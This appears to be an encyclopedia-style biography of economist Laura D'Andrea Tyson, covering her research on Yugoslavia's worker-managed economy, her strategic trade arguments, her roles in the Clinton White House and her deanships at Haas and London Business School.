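# Laura D'Andrea Tyson: economist, Clinton adviser and business school dean

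## MIT, Princeton and the study of Yugoslavia's worker-managed economy

Laura D'Andrea Tyson (born 1947) is an American economist who has worked in universities, in government and on company boards. She began her career studying the economics of socialist Yugoslavia. From 1993 to 1995 she chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), a White House body of three economists that gives the president economic analysis. She then directed his National Economic Council (NEC) until December 1996. Clinton had created the NEC in 1993 to coordinate economic policy among the departments and bring him their options. She was the first woman to hold either post. She later ran the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley (1998 to 2001) and London Business School (2002 to 2006), and she served on advisory bodies under President Barack Obama. Much of her recent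 research is on how automation affects work.

Tyson graduated from Smith College in 1969. Her parents had advised her to study business, but a single economics course changed her mind, according to *Minder of the Gaps* (Clift 2012), a profile in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. She told Clift that she always saw economics as "a great tool for doing public policy". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), her adviser was Evsey Domar, a Russian-born economist known for a model of economic growth, who interested her in Soviet-style command economies. Her doctoral thesis was *Inflation in Yugoslavia, 1962-1972* (1974). She taught at Princeton as an assistant professor from 1974 to 1977, consulted for a while for the World Bank on the socialist economies of eastern Europe, and moved to Berkeley. Clift and her Haas profile on ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, date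 the move to 1978, while other biographies give 1977.

### Why economists studied Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's communist government turned away from Soviet-style planning in the early 1950s. A 1950 law gave workers the management of state enterprises, and reforms in the mid-1960s gave those enterprises real autonomy. Burger (1984) describes the resulting system in *Yugoslavia's Economic Crisis*. Workers controlled their firm but did not own its capital, which belonged to society. The firm chose its investments, borrowed from banks and, at least in principle, set its own prices and pay. Plans were only guidance, and firms departed from them on a large scale. Private businesses could employ no more than five people and mattered mainly in farming and crafts; the socialized sector earned 87 percent of gross income in 1980. The state still capped prices and wages most of the time, and in the 1970s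 it added "social compacts", agreements on pay and social insurance that firms and trade unions signed with a government.

Yugoslav planners and social scientists expected this arrangement to avoid both the rigidity of central planning and the periodic crises of capitalism, and in the 1960s the country's economy was among the fastest-growing in the world. In *The Impact of External Economic Disturbances on Yugoslavia*, Tyson and Neuberger (1978) gave a more practical reason for studying it, which was that other Eastern European countries might follow Yugoslavia's path, since it too had started from the planned-economy model.

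There was also a puzzle in the theory. A conventional firm hires people at the going wage and its owners keep what is left. In a worker-managed firm the workers share whatever remains after the other costs, so there is no wage bill to keep down. Benjamin Ward, an American economist, proposed in 1958 that such a firm would maximize income per worker:

y = (pQ − F)/L

Here p is the price of the product, Q is the quantity the firm makes, F is its fixed cost (such as a charge for the use of capital) and L is the number of workers.

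Suppose a firm has a fixed cost of F = 100 and produces Q = 10√L, so that each additional worker adds less than the one before. Setting the derivative of y with respect to L to zero gives √L = 20/p. At a price of 2, income per worker is highest with 100 workers. The firm makes 100 units, takes in 200, pays its fixed cost of 100 and has 1.00 left for each worker.

Now the price rises to 2.5. If all 100 workers stay, revenue is 250 and each gets 1.50. But the last worker adds only about 1.25 to revenue while drawing 1.50, so the others would gain from a smaller workforce. Income per worker is now highest with 64 workers, who make 80 units, bring in 200 as before and get 1.56 each. The higher price has reduced both employment and output. A conventional firm with the same technology and a wage of 1.00 would have grown from 100 workers to about 156. The effect of fixed costs is also odd. At a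 price of 2, raising F from 100 to 120 increases the best workforce to 144, because sharing the higher fixed cost among more people leaves each worker with more income.

Domar, Tyson's adviser, applied the model to the Soviet collective farm in 1966 and found that the result depended on its assumptions. If the farm makes several products, or if the number of people willing to join depends on the income it offers, a higher price may raise output instead of lowering it. In 1970 Jaroslav Vanek, an economist at Cornell, developed a theory of an entire economy of worker-managed firms. He argued that new firms would enter wherever incomes were high, raising output in the long run even though existing firms had no reason to expand. A simpler objection is that, in the example, 64 people must expel 36 colleagues to gain 0.06 each.

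In Burger's totals, employment, excluding the self-employed, rose from 3.6 million in 1966 to 4.8 million in 1975, while the cost of living rose by an average of 22 percent a year. These totals do not look much like Ward's shrinking firm, but they don't test his model. In the example only the ratio of F to p matters, so a general inflation that doubles both doesn't change the best workforce size.

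### Pay, prices and the shock of 1974

Tyson's own papers were about pay, prices and investment. In *Yugoslav firm* (1975), written for the International Labour Organization, she compared the theory of worker management with the reality, using investment decisions as her case. *The Determination of Wages and Prices in Yugoslavia* (1975) and *A Permanent Income Hypothesis for the Yugoslav Firm* (1975) appeared at Princeton. The term "permanent income" comes from Milton Friedman, who argued that households base their spending more on the income they expect over the long run than on what they have just received. Applied to a worker-managed firm, the idea would imply that workers do not immediately pay themselves all the income from a good quarter.

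Inflation was the larger subject. *The Yugoslav inflation: Some competing hypotheses* appeared in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* in 1977. In a paper a year later, Tyson and Egon Neuberger, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, tested two rival explanations against data. In the first, firms add a markup to what they pay for labor and materials, so prices rise when those costs do. In the second, the monetarist explanation, the money supply drives up prices whenever it grows faster than output. Neuberger and Tyson credit the paper's statistical work to her alone.

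For the cost explanation, she estimated linked equations for prices and wages on quarterly data from 1962 to the third quarter of 1976. In the price equation, the growth of industrial producer prices depends on wage growth, import prices one quarter earlier and the strength of demand. A 1 percent rise in wages went with a price rise of about 0.25 percent when estimated by ordinary least squares, and of 0.29 to 0.42 percent by a method that allows for wages and prices affecting each other at the same time. Her 1977 estimates had been higher, at 0.42 to 0.49 percent.

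The wage equation is the closest thing in the paper to an account of how worker-managed firms set pay. Wages followed the growth of net income per worker two quarters before, the inflation that workers expected (she used the previous quarter's figure) and conditions in the labor and product markets. Net income per worker is close to the y of the textbook model, where y is simply what workers receive. In the paper's equation, it affects pay after a delay and alongside other influences, including unemployment, which does not appear in Ward's formula. The estimated response to expected inflation depended heavily on the method. For each 1 percent of expected inflation, wages rose 0.42 to 0.52 percent by least squares and 0.64 to 0.81 percent by the other technique, whose margin of error did not rule out full compensation. Tyson and Neuberger preferred the higher figures, partly because theory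 suggests that workers who recognize that inflation erodes their pay will ask for full compensation.

The monetarist explanation fit Yugoslavia's inflation well from 1968 to 1972 but poorly from 1972 to 1976. In the first period, the money supply grew 11.0 percentage points a year faster than output, and retail prices rose by 11.8 percent a year, close to what the theory predicts. In the second, prices rose by about 20 percent a year, nearly 14 points less than money growth implied. Tyson and Neuberger suggested that price controls had held inflation down, especially in 1976, and that firms' demand for cash was unstable. New accounting rules in 1976 led enterprises to increase their cash holdings by 110 percent. These results weaken the monetarist explanation for the 1970s but do not rule it out, since price controls can postpone inflation as well as prevent it.

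The jump in world oil and commodity prices gave the cost equations something to explain. Yugoslavia's import prices rose by 48 percent in 1974. By Tyson's estimates a 1 percent rise in import prices lifted domestic producer prices by 0.15 to 0.21 percent directly. There is then a second route, in which dearer goods raise retail prices, workers raise their pay to keep up, and firms pass on the higher pay. The full effect is

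α = a₂ / (1 − a₁b₂c₁)

where a₂ is the direct effect of import prices, a₁ the response of producer prices to wages, b₂ the response of wages to expected inflation and c₁ the response of retail prices to producer prices. It came to between 0.17 and 0.26, so the wage-price spiral added rather little. Part of this follows from the set-up. The equations take the prices of services and farm goods as given, so dearer imports cannot reach them, and both belong to the retail index that workers watch. Even so, the imported shock accounted in the short run for 7.2 to 10.0 points of inflation, between a quarter and a third of the rise in industrial producer prices in 1974.

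Trade also spread the Western recession to Yugoslavia. Using quarterly data from 1968 to mid-1976, Tyson estimated how far Yugoslav exports depended on industrial production in the main Western customer countries. That production fell by 7.2 percent in 1975, which implied that exports would fall by 6.8 to 11.5 percent. They fell by 5.2 percent, so the recession abroad was more than enough to explain the drop. She could not establish whether lower prices would have increased exports, because the estimated effect of price was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for domestic supply conditions. A 1 percent rise in domestic output raised imports by 0.79 percent in the short run and 2.26 percent in the long run. This made growth expensive in foreign currency, and the trade deficit reached $3.1 billion in 1974.

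The government at first chose growth anyway, keeping up an expansionary policy until mid-1975. It then tightened policy and broadened price controls. Inflation fell and the current account moved into a small surplus in 1976, while registered unemployment reached a record 637,000. Tyson and Neuberger concluded that worker management did not shelter Yugoslavia from the trade-offs between stable prices, employment and external balance that most other market economies faced. For such questions, they thought it better to regard the country as a small, protected market economy than as a planned one. They thought an incomes policy (official limits on pay growth) would have reduced the damage in 1974 and 1975, but real wages had stagnated in the two years before and the government was unable or unwilling to impose one.

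Later researchers returned to both parts of this work. In *Wage determination under labor-management*, Estrin and Svejnar (1983) tested rival explanations of pay in Yugoslavia and found that workers' incomes varied with output prices, the interest rate, industry structure and production efficiency. This fits the view that pay depended on how well the firm did, and they considered the resulting wide income gaps a serious problem for worker-managed economies. In *Inflation and the real wage in Yugoslavia*, Gapinski used annual data from 1952 to 1987 and found that labor market conditions mattered less and less for wage inflation. He gave more weight to credit growth than Tyson and Neuberger had, though he too thought an incomes policy worth considering.

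Tyson also wrote two overviews of the Yugoslav economy. *The Yugoslav economy in the 1970s* (1977) is a 56-page survey for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. *The Yugoslav Economic System and Its Performance in the 1970s* (1980) is a 112-page book published by Berkeley's Institute of International Studies. Ostojic (1982) reviewed the book in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*.

### Debt, adjustment and worker participation

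By the time that review came out, the system was in serious trouble. Burger reports inflation of 45 to 50 percent a year in early 1981 and a fall of about 16 percent in real incomes in the socialized sector between 1980 and 1982. Yugoslavs blamed the world recession, oil prices and interest rates, as well as bad management and "political investments", such as the steelworks that every republic wanted. Burger thought these causes were real but secondary to years of overinvestment, at rates that only Japan matched.

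Tyson returned to the crisis in *Conditionality and Adjustment in Hungary and Yugoslavia* (1986), written with Sherman Robinson, a Berkeley colleague, and Leyla Woods of the US Department of Commerce. They examined what difference the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had made in the two countries between 1980 and 1984. The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, on conditions that usually include devaluation, limits on credit and wages, and freer prices. The three economists had little evidence because the IMF and its borrowers kept the terms secret, and Hungary had released nothing about its own. They used what they called "informed speculation", comparing what happened with what each country's system and recent history suggested would have happened without the IMF.

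They largely cleared the IMF of blame for austerity. A country's spending on consumption, investment and government equals its output plus imports minus exports. If foreign lenders stop financing the gap between imports and exports, spending at home has to fall, whatever the economic system. The IMF could influence how fast this happened and who bore the burden. They thought speed mattered a great deal, because an economy that cannot quickly shift resources into exports or replace imported parts loses output. In the short run, they believed, such losses would far exceed any gain from better prices.

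They were more skeptical of the advice to "get the prices right". Firms in both countries operated under a soft budget constraint, meaning that they expected the authorities to rescue them if they lost money, so they had less reason to respond to a higher interest rate or a more expensive dollar. This also counts against the textbook model, in which workers feel every change in price or cost in their own pay. But Tyson and her colleagues did not conclude that firms ignored prices. Surveys and interviews showed that managers and workers knew their costs and prices and worried about falling sales, so the question was how strongly firms responded. They added that direct controls on investment and foreign exchange, despite their faults, worked when a payments crisis forced the authorities to act, although control over the economy as a whole had been much weaker in Yugoslavia than in Hungary during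 the 1970s.

Tyson was by then turning to trade and high technology, but she returned to the role of workers in the firm, this time in capitalist economies. In *Participation, Productivity, and the Firm's Environment*, Levine and Tyson (1990) surveyed the research on whether employees are more productive when they have a say in decisions. They tied the question to global competition and to the success of Japanese and other companies that involved their workers. Theory gave no clear answer. Employees may know things that managers don't, and may work harder to carry out decisions they helped make, but consultation takes time and sharing the proceeds tempts people to rely on others' effort. The empirical studies usually found a positive but often small effect.

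David Levine and Tyson then asked what sustains participation where it works. Within the firm, they identified a share in profits or productivity gains, secure long-term jobs, measures that build group cohesion (such as narrow pay differences), and guaranteed individual rights (such as protection against arbitrary dismissal). Each is easier to offer in some economies than in others. Promising job security is expensive in a deep recession, when competitors can lay people off, and a company that narrows its pay scale may lose its best employees to firms that have not. Managers may therefore have good reason to avoid participation even where it would raise productivity.

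## High-technology trade and the Clinton White House, 1983 to 1996

In the early 1980s Tyson turned from studying worker-managed firms to asking why US manufacturers were losing ground to Japan, a question that was starting to worry American politicians. In 1982 she helped start the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a research group on trade, technology and industry, and from 1988 to 1992 she was its research director. Her closest partner there was the political scientist John Zysman. BRIE's members doubted that free trade was the best policy for a country whose rivals did not practice it, and most economists disagreed with them. "We got pounded," Zysman told the Los Angeles Times for its 1993 profile of Tyson, *Outsider Navigates the Beltway*.

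Zysman and Tyson edited *American Industry in International Competition* (1983), a set of industry case studies. With William Dickens, they also edited *The Dynamics of Trade and Employment* (1988), which examined why US manufacturing jobs declined in apparel, automobiles, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. According to Clift, Tyson found that the strong dollar and slow growth abroad mattered, but less than Washington's adherence to free trade while other governments followed different rules. Four industries are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly in a decade when the dollar rose by roughly half and then fell back.

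### The argument of *Who's Bashing Whom?*

Tyson stated her position most fully in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992), a book on trade conflict in high-technology industries in which she called herself a "cautious activist". Parts of the book also appear in her chapter *Managing Trade Conflict in High-Technology Industries*, which begins with the textbook account of trade. In that account, Australia exports wool because its land and climate suit sheep. Such differences do not explain why the United States, Germany and Japan, which have similar labor, capital and land, sell each other computers and cars. Tyson argued that countries create their advantages in such industries, partly through policy.

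A chip maker's unit cost falls with scale and experience. If it falls by 20 percent each time the firm's total past output doubles, a firm that has made eight times as many chips as a newcomer is three doublings ahead, and its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half the newcomer's. An equally capable newcomer may never catch up. A government that reserves its home market for its own firms gives them that early volume.

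A subsidy can have the same effect, as the trade economist Paul Krugman illustrated in a 1987 article, *Is Free Trade Passé?* Suppose Boeing and Airbus can each build a new airliner. Either would earn 100 if it built alone, but if both build, each loses 5. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10, Airbus profits whatever Boeing does (5 if both build, 110 if it builds alone), so Boeing stays out and Europe collects a profit of 100 for a subsidy of 10. But if Washington also pays 10, both firms build, and each side is 5 worse off after counting the cost of its subsidy.

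The remaining step in Tyson's argument is that high-technology industries produce spillovers, benefits that reach people who didn't pay for them. These industries accounted for 20 percent of US output but did about 60 percent of industrial research. They paid high wages, and she cited studies finding that society gained far more from industrial research than the companies that paid for it did. She wrote that a dollar of computer exports and a dollar of shoe exports have the same effect on the trade balance but different effects on wages, skills and productivity. If she is right, a country that loses a high-technology industry loses more than the industry's profits.

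Tyson thought Japan was the hardest market to enter. In 1985, domestic suppliers held about 94 percent of Japan's market for high-technology products, compared with 84 percent in the United States, 60 percent in France and 43 percent in West Germany. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because big economies import a smaller share of almost everything and the American figure was only 10 points below Japan's. In a note to the chapter, Tyson conceded that the theory's models rest on very restrictive assumptions and that most of the available evidence, though flawed, suggested that such policies often make the country that adopts them poorer.

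Her remedies were therefore more limited than her reputation suggested. She wanted enforceable international rules on subsidies, government purchasing, patents and competition, modeled on the European Community's single market, but expected these to take years. Until then, she thought, the US government had three choices when a foreign barrier hurt an American industry: accept the damage, offset it at home, or negotiate the barrier away under threat of retaliation. She preferred the third, which US law allowed under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act and its 1988 extension, "Super 301".

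Tyson was much less keen on tariffs against "dumping", the sale of goods abroad below a fair price. US officials often worked out the fair price from an estimate of the foreign firm's average cost plus an arbitrary 8 percent profit, so the law could punish a company for being efficient. She wanted to reserve it for predatory pricing, where a firm cuts prices to drive out rivals. She also disliked agreements that made foreign sellers raise their prices, since these encourage cartels. She often preferred to counter foreign subsidies with a matching subsidy rather than a tariff, because a tariff raises costs for American buyers and doesn't help American firms selling abroad.

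Tyson's simplest case is Motorola, which had the most compact cellular telephone of the mid-1980s. Japanese licensing rules kept it out of the Tokyo-Nagoya region, supposedly for lack of radio frequencies. After the United States threatened retaliation, Japan made the frequencies available in June 1990. The case is persuasive, but Tyson consulted for Motorola in 1989 and 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton's Picks*.

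### The semiconductor agreement

The American share of the open world market for semiconductors fell from 60 percent in 1975 to under 50 percent in 1985, while Japan's share rose from 20 to 40 percent, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The fiercest fight was over DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. DRAMs from different firms are nearly interchangeable, a new generation arrives about every three years, and most of the cost comes before the first sale. In a slump, each producer is therefore tempted to cut its price almost to the small cost of making one more chip.

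In the 1986 agreement, Japan agreed to stop its firms dumping chips in the United States and elsewhere, and to help foreign producers reach 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes what followed. In March 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, the first such retaliation against Japan since World War II. The foreign share of the Japanese market, roughly a tenth in the mid-1980s, reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992 and fluctuated afterwards.

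The price provisions helped chip prices more than double in a little over a year, though some of the increase would have happened anyway because demand for computers was recovering. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the increase added over $100 to a $600 personal computer, Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports. The provisions also partly violated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade, and angered American computer makers. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organized against them, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

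Tyson agreed that the price floor had led Japanese DRAM makers to act as a cartel at their customers' expense. But she thought the access provisions had worked, and that Japan would not have accepted them without the pressure of the dumping cases. If she was right, the agreement's access provisions cannot simply be separated from its price floor.

The 20.2 percent figure is still hard to interpret. Tyson attributed much of the increase to a concerted effort by Japanese chip companies to meet the target in their own purchases. Companies threatened with tariffs would have made that effort whether or not they had been shutting foreigners out before. The increase shows that the threat changed what they bought, but it does not prove that the market had been closed. Irwin notes that the evidence for a closed market was circumstantial.

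### The dispute over her appointment

Tyson met Clinton in August 1992, when Robert Reich, a friend and later his labor secretary, got her invited to a meeting of economists in Little Rock. At the meeting, she argued that the right policies could save American manufacturing jobs. Clinton wrote in his memoirs that he chose her for her knowledge of technology, manufacturing and trade, subjects he thought economic policy had neglected.

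When Clinton named Tyson to chair the CEA that December, many economists were appalled. Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, had seemed certain to get the job until a controversy over his views on the environment and poor countries, according to Risen and Lauter, *Laura Tyson* (1993). Others had expected Krugman. Some critics objected to her field because CEA chairs had usually been macroeconomists, who study the economy as a whole. Krugman said that Alan Blinder of Princeton, whom she recruited to the council, would supply "necessary analytical skills that Laura Tyson lacks." Robert Barro of Harvard wrote that the post was a waste of time for the best economists, and that in this sense her selection was "just fine."

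Besides the insults, Tyson's critics made substantive objections. Krugman accepted that a well-chosen subsidy could benefit the country, but he doubted that a government under pressure from industries would choose well, and he feared that other countries would retaliate. He argued that free trade was a rule simple enough to defend, and so "may be the best policy that the country is likely to get." Jagdish Bhagwati, a trade economist who had once been her mentor, objected that she would overturn the basis of postwar trade policy. Tyson acknowledged that the 301 threats harmed that system, because the United States acted as judge in its own case and demanded concessions without offering any. She defended the threats on the grounds that the United States had generally sought openings for all foreign suppliers, and that the alternative was a world full of barriers.

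James Galbraith, an economist at the University of Texas, defended Tyson in The American Prospect (1993), a liberal magazine that Reich had co-founded. He argued that governments already managed high-technology trade nearly everywhere, and that if the United States stood back, Japan and the European Community would decide the outcome. He wrote that Tyson collected and weighed evidence case by case, which offended economists who preferred to deduce policy from a model.

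Krugman and Tyson's views were closer than their quarrel suggests. According to a later essay in The American Prospect, Krugman had himself suggested in 1990 spending $10 billion a year on industrial research consortia in a few "strategic" sectors. They disagreed mostly about how far to trust the government and whether to add trade threats to subsidies. Tyson's cases offer some support for threats, but her three successes (cellular telephones, supercomputers and semiconductors) all involved Japan. Because Japan depended heavily on the American market and on American military protection, these cases are little evidence that threats would work against other countries.

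### In the Clinton White House

The Senate confirmed her, and she took office in February 1993. The CEA runs no programs, so its influence depends on whether the president listens. Robert Rubin, the first director of the NEC, saw more of Clinton than she did. She recruited Blinder and Joseph Stiglitz of Stanford, who later won a Nobel Prize, although economists had predicted that nobody good would work for her. She told Risen and Lauter that the administration had no broad industrial policy. It would support research with a national purpose, such as cleaner cars, but nobody was "picking a bunch of industries" to grow.

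The first fight was over the budget deficit. Cutting a deficit immediately takes spending power out of the economy, in the hope that lower government borrowing will reduce long-term interest rates and raise private investment. Tyson worried that cutting too fast would endanger the recovery while unemployment was still about 7 percent. She supported a short-term spending stimulus, which the Senate blocked, and a tax on the energy content of fuels, which Congress rejected. Clinton sided with Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen and others who wanted to cut the deficit first.

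In a 2001 PBS interview, *Laura Tyson*, she played down the disagreement, saying the advisers had differed over about $20 billion across five years in a $6 trillion economy. That is less than 0.1 percent of output a year, and about 4 percent of the final package, which Bentsen put at some $500 billion over five years in the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Treasury Lloyd Bentsen* (1993). If her figure is right, the argument she lost was about pace much more than direction. The budget passed in August 1993 without a Republican vote.

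The Council of Economic Advisers (1994) published its first annual report under Tyson that February. In an accompanying message, Clinton credited his policies with "rising output, increasing employment, and falling deficits." The deficit fell from $290 billion in 1992 to $107 billion in 1996. But the recovery had begun in the spring of 1991, before Clinton took office, and growth raised tax receipts independently of his budget policies.

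On Japan, the administration at first sounded much like her book. It wanted "results-oriented" agreements and hoped to extend import targets beyond semiconductors. Her own role is harder to trace. She did much of the preparation for an April 1993 meeting with Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa, but Rubin and Bentsen attended without her. Mickey Kantor, the US trade representative, negotiated with Japan. In February 1994 Miyazawa's successor, Morihiro Hosokawa, refused to accept numerical targets. In June 1995, after Washington had threatened 100 percent tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, the two countries settled a dispute over cars and parts. Japan had seen what happened with the 20 percent figure for semiconductors, and it again would not guarantee a target.

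Congress passed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the Bush administration had negotiated with Canada and Mexico, in November 1993. Tyson recalled that it followed the budget partly because health and welfare reform were not ready and partly because Republicans would vote for it. Bentsen pushed hardest for it. Tyson supported it but thought it mattered much more to Mexico's economy than to America's.

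The Uruguay Round, a new GATT agreement, was closer to her own program. It lowered tariffs, covered patents and services, and set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels of experts would settle disputes. In 1992 she had written that even a successful round would leave GATT without an adequate way to judge disputes, so the WTO was more than she had expected. The US government had been asking for something like it since 1986, and she did not claim it as her idea.

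### The debate with James Goldsmith

On November 15, 1994, two weeks before Congress voted on the agreement, Tyson defended it on Charlie Rose's television program against James Goldsmith, a former corporate raider and a member of the European Parliament. Goldsmith wrote *The Trap*, which had been a bestseller in France, and *The Case Against GATT* (1994).

Goldsmith argued that trade had changed because four billion people, in China, India and elsewhere, had just joined the world market. Technology and capital could now move anywhere, he said, so factories differed only in wages, and one American worker cost as much as 47 Vietnamese workers. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he asks Tyson to imagine running a company that has sales of $500 million and spends a quarter of that on wages. He says that moving abroad would save it $100 million a year and that a competitor who stayed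 at home could not survive.

Tyson agreed that the arithmetic was correct for companies with high labor costs that could produce anywhere, but said those companies had long since moved or would move in any case. Most American investment abroad, she said, went to high-wage countries, because firms wanted to sell there and trade barriers kept their exports out. She argued that since US tariffs were already low, the agreement would mainly lower other countries' barriers, giving firms a reason to stay. She also said that the economy had added five million jobs since January 1993, and that any fall in manufacturing employment was "primarily" due to productivity.

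Some of her other points were weaker. She said that each billion dollars of exports supported about 17,000 jobs. Goldsmith answered that the country had a trade deficit of $150 billion, which by her ratio would mean about 2.5 million lost jobs. She replied that there was no simple relationship between the trade balance and jobs. Most economists would agree, since total employment depends mainly on demand and interest rates, but then her export figure is weak evidence about total employment too. When he said that real earnings had fallen 19 percent over twenty years, she blamed the recent recession, which cannot explain a twenty-year decline.

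Tyson and Goldsmith also argued over a forecast. Tyson cited a new study that put the American gain at about $150 billion a year after ten years, or $1,700 per family, a figure that Clinton (1994) also used in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Goldsmith pointed out that a year earlier the official estimate had been $213 billion for the whole world. He had reason to distrust estimates that grew as the vote approached. The average gain per family also didn't show who would lose. Congress approved the agreement by large majorities.

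The mass unemployment that Goldsmith predicted did not occur in the United States. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent in 2000. Manufacturing employment held at around 17 million until then, but dropped by almost a third over the next ten years. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets with different levels of exposure to Chinese imports. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from those imports, and found lower employment and wages in the most exposed places. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese import competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

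On these estimates, Tyson was right that trade was not the main cause of the decline, at least up to 2007. But she had treated companies moving for cheap labor as a problem that was largely over, and the biggest wave was still to come. The research is relevant to Goldsmith's broader claim, which Tyson resisted, that opening trade with very poor countries could do lasting harm to some American workers. It does not directly test the agreement she was defending, because China joined the WTO only in December 2001.

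### Directing the National Economic Council

Rubin became Treasury secretary in January 1995, and on February 21 Clinton named Tyson to succeed him at the NEC. In her *Remarks at Appointment to Position by President Bill Clinton* (1995) she admitted to being "a little unnerved". She now had to coordinate other people's advice as well as give her own. She was the first person to have both chaired the CEA and directed the NEC. Kevin Hassett has since done the same, chairing the CEA from 2017 to 2019 and becoming NEC director in 2025, so older biographies that call her the only one are out of date.

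During the changeover she helped deal with a financial crisis in Mexico, which was close to defaulting on its debts. The Treasury called her in about a month before the administration acted. She told PBS that the advisers wanted to stop the panic from spreading to other developing economies. They recommended a rescue to Clinton, she said, but warned him that it was unpopular and might fail. The United States lent Mexico money from a Treasury fund, and Mexico repaid it early, in January 1997. Tyson later conceded that the administration had pressed countries such as South Korea to open their financial markets without enough thought for the risks, though the Treasury had led that effort and she had not been involved.

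The main domestic struggle was with the Republicans who had won Congress in November 1994. They wanted to balance the budget in seven years, cut taxes, and make large savings in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. In June 1995 Clinton proposed balancing the budget in ten years. When the two sides failed to agree on spending bills, much of the government closed from November 14 to 19, 1995, and again from December 16 to January 6, 1996. Leon Panetta, the White House chief of staff, led the negotiations for Clinton, and Tyson's office worked on the economics behind his offers.

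Much of the budget dispute was about growth forecasts. If growth is 0.2 percentage points a year faster than expected for seven years, a $7 trillion economy ends up about $100 billion larger, and the government collects perhaps $20 billion more in tax in the seventh year, which reduces the deficit without spending cuts. Congress insisted on its own budget office's more cautious assumptions, and in January 1996 Clinton offered a seven-year plan that used them. Tyson recalled that the administration had discussed whether new technology might raise long-run growth, and had worked with a range of estimates. She left the administration in December 1996. Growth in the late 1990s exceeded both sides' forecasts, and the budget was in surplus by 1998.

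By then opinion of her had improved. The *Los Angeles Times* had already written in July 1993 that the protests against her appointment looked "increasingly silly", and in May 1995 *USA Today* headed a profile "Even critics give her high marks". Charles Schultze, formerly President Carter's chief economist, found her pragmatic. Krugman was harder to persuade, and in *Peddling Prosperity* (1994) he attacked the advocates of strategic trade as "policy entrepreneurs". In 2019, though, he wrote that he and other economists of the 1990s had missed how badly imports could hurt particular communities.

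Some later praise, by contrast, overstates the effect of Tyson's trade policy. Clift quotes James and Julianne Cicarelli, who wrote in *Distinguished Women Economists* (2003) that the managed trade she urged on Clinton was "instrumental" in the trade boom of the late 1990s. The deals with Japan covered a handful of products, and the Japanese government refused the targets that would have made them managed trade in her sense.

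## Business school dean, company director and adviser to Obama

Tyson returned to Berkeley after leaving the White House and became dean of its Haas School of Business in 1998. She was then the only woman running a major American business school and the first dean at Berkeley with an endowed post, as Marcott notes in *Women of Influence* (2020).

The school was short of private money. Its endowment and alumni donations were far smaller than Harvard's, and it had lived mostly on public funds and tuition, Braid reported in *The Clinton connection*, a newspaper article from the end of Tyson's term. Tyson negotiated a joint executive MBA with Columbia Business School, which ran for about ten years and let experienced managers earn a degree from both schools. In 2001 the school opened a one-year master's in financial engineering. Tyson also put new effort into teaching and research on the social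 responsibility of business, Clear Admit reported. Her Washington contacts helped too, bringing visitors such as Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Berkeley's chancellor, Carol Christ, later credited her with programs that "laid the foundation for the school's financial and reputational strengths". Christ said this when announcing Tyson's return as interim dean (Clear Admit, *Renowned Economics Professor Laura Tyson to Serve as Berkeley Haas Interim Dean*), so she was unlikely to be critical. Three years is also a short time in which to change a business school.

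### London Business School

Tyson might have returned to government if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. Charlene Barshefsky, Clinton's former trade representative, said in the profile *Success and failure* that Tyson could have had any of several cabinet posts. At the Davos meeting in early 2001, Tyson ran into John Quelch, the dean of London Business School, who told her he was about to resign. She succeeded him in January 2002, becoming the first woman in the job.

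The school was the only British one in the international top ten, and about 85 percent of its full-time MBA students came from outside Britain. It wanted more private money and a better-known name in the United States. Some of the doubts Braid recorded were really about Quelch. A rival called him "the e-mail dean" because he traveled so much, and lecturers' unions objected to his salary of £266,000, when the head of the University of Edinburgh earned £149,000. Braid expected Tyson to be away often too, and to cost no less, but thought her more diplomatic manner would cause less resentment. There were also complaints that the school had too few female professors.

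An interviewer for The Register (2005) called her arrival a turning point for the school's brand, which people had often confused with the London School of Economics. He credited her fame and partnerships with companies such as CNN. In 2009 the Financial Times ranked the school's MBA joint first in the world with Wharton's. Tyson had left more than two years earlier, but the ranking gives a lot of weight to what graduates earn three years after finishing, so it partly measured students from her time. She was still discussing money and the shortage of women in *Spotlight on Laura D. Tyson* (2006), an interview published the year she left.

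### The Tyson Report

Her best-known work in Britain was about company boards. British boards include non-executive directors, who advise on strategy and monitor the executives but don't manage the company. In 2002 the government asked Derek Higgs, an investment banker, to review their role. Ministers hoped that better boards would raise productivity, and the collapse of Enron and WorldCom in the United States had made the subject urgent, as Amble reported in *Review recommends major boardroom changes* (2003). Higgs's main proposal was that at least half of each board should be independent of the executives.

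He also found that boards recruited from a small circle. Women made up about 30 percent of managers in British companies but held 6 percent of non-executive posts. Foreigners held 7 percent and Britons from ethnic minorities 1 percent. In the survey that accompanied his review, summarized in Ipsos' *Reviewing Non-Executive Directors*, 48 percent of non-executives got their posts through personal contact with a board member, 4 percent had a formal interview, and 1 percent had answered an advertisement.

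Higgs suggested that a group of business leaders and others draw up a list of about 100 suitable people from outside business. The Department of Trade and Industry asked Tyson to chair the group. She declined to produce the list, and wrote the group's findings herself in *The Tyson Report on the Recruitment and Development of Non-Executive Directors*, published by London Business School in 2003.

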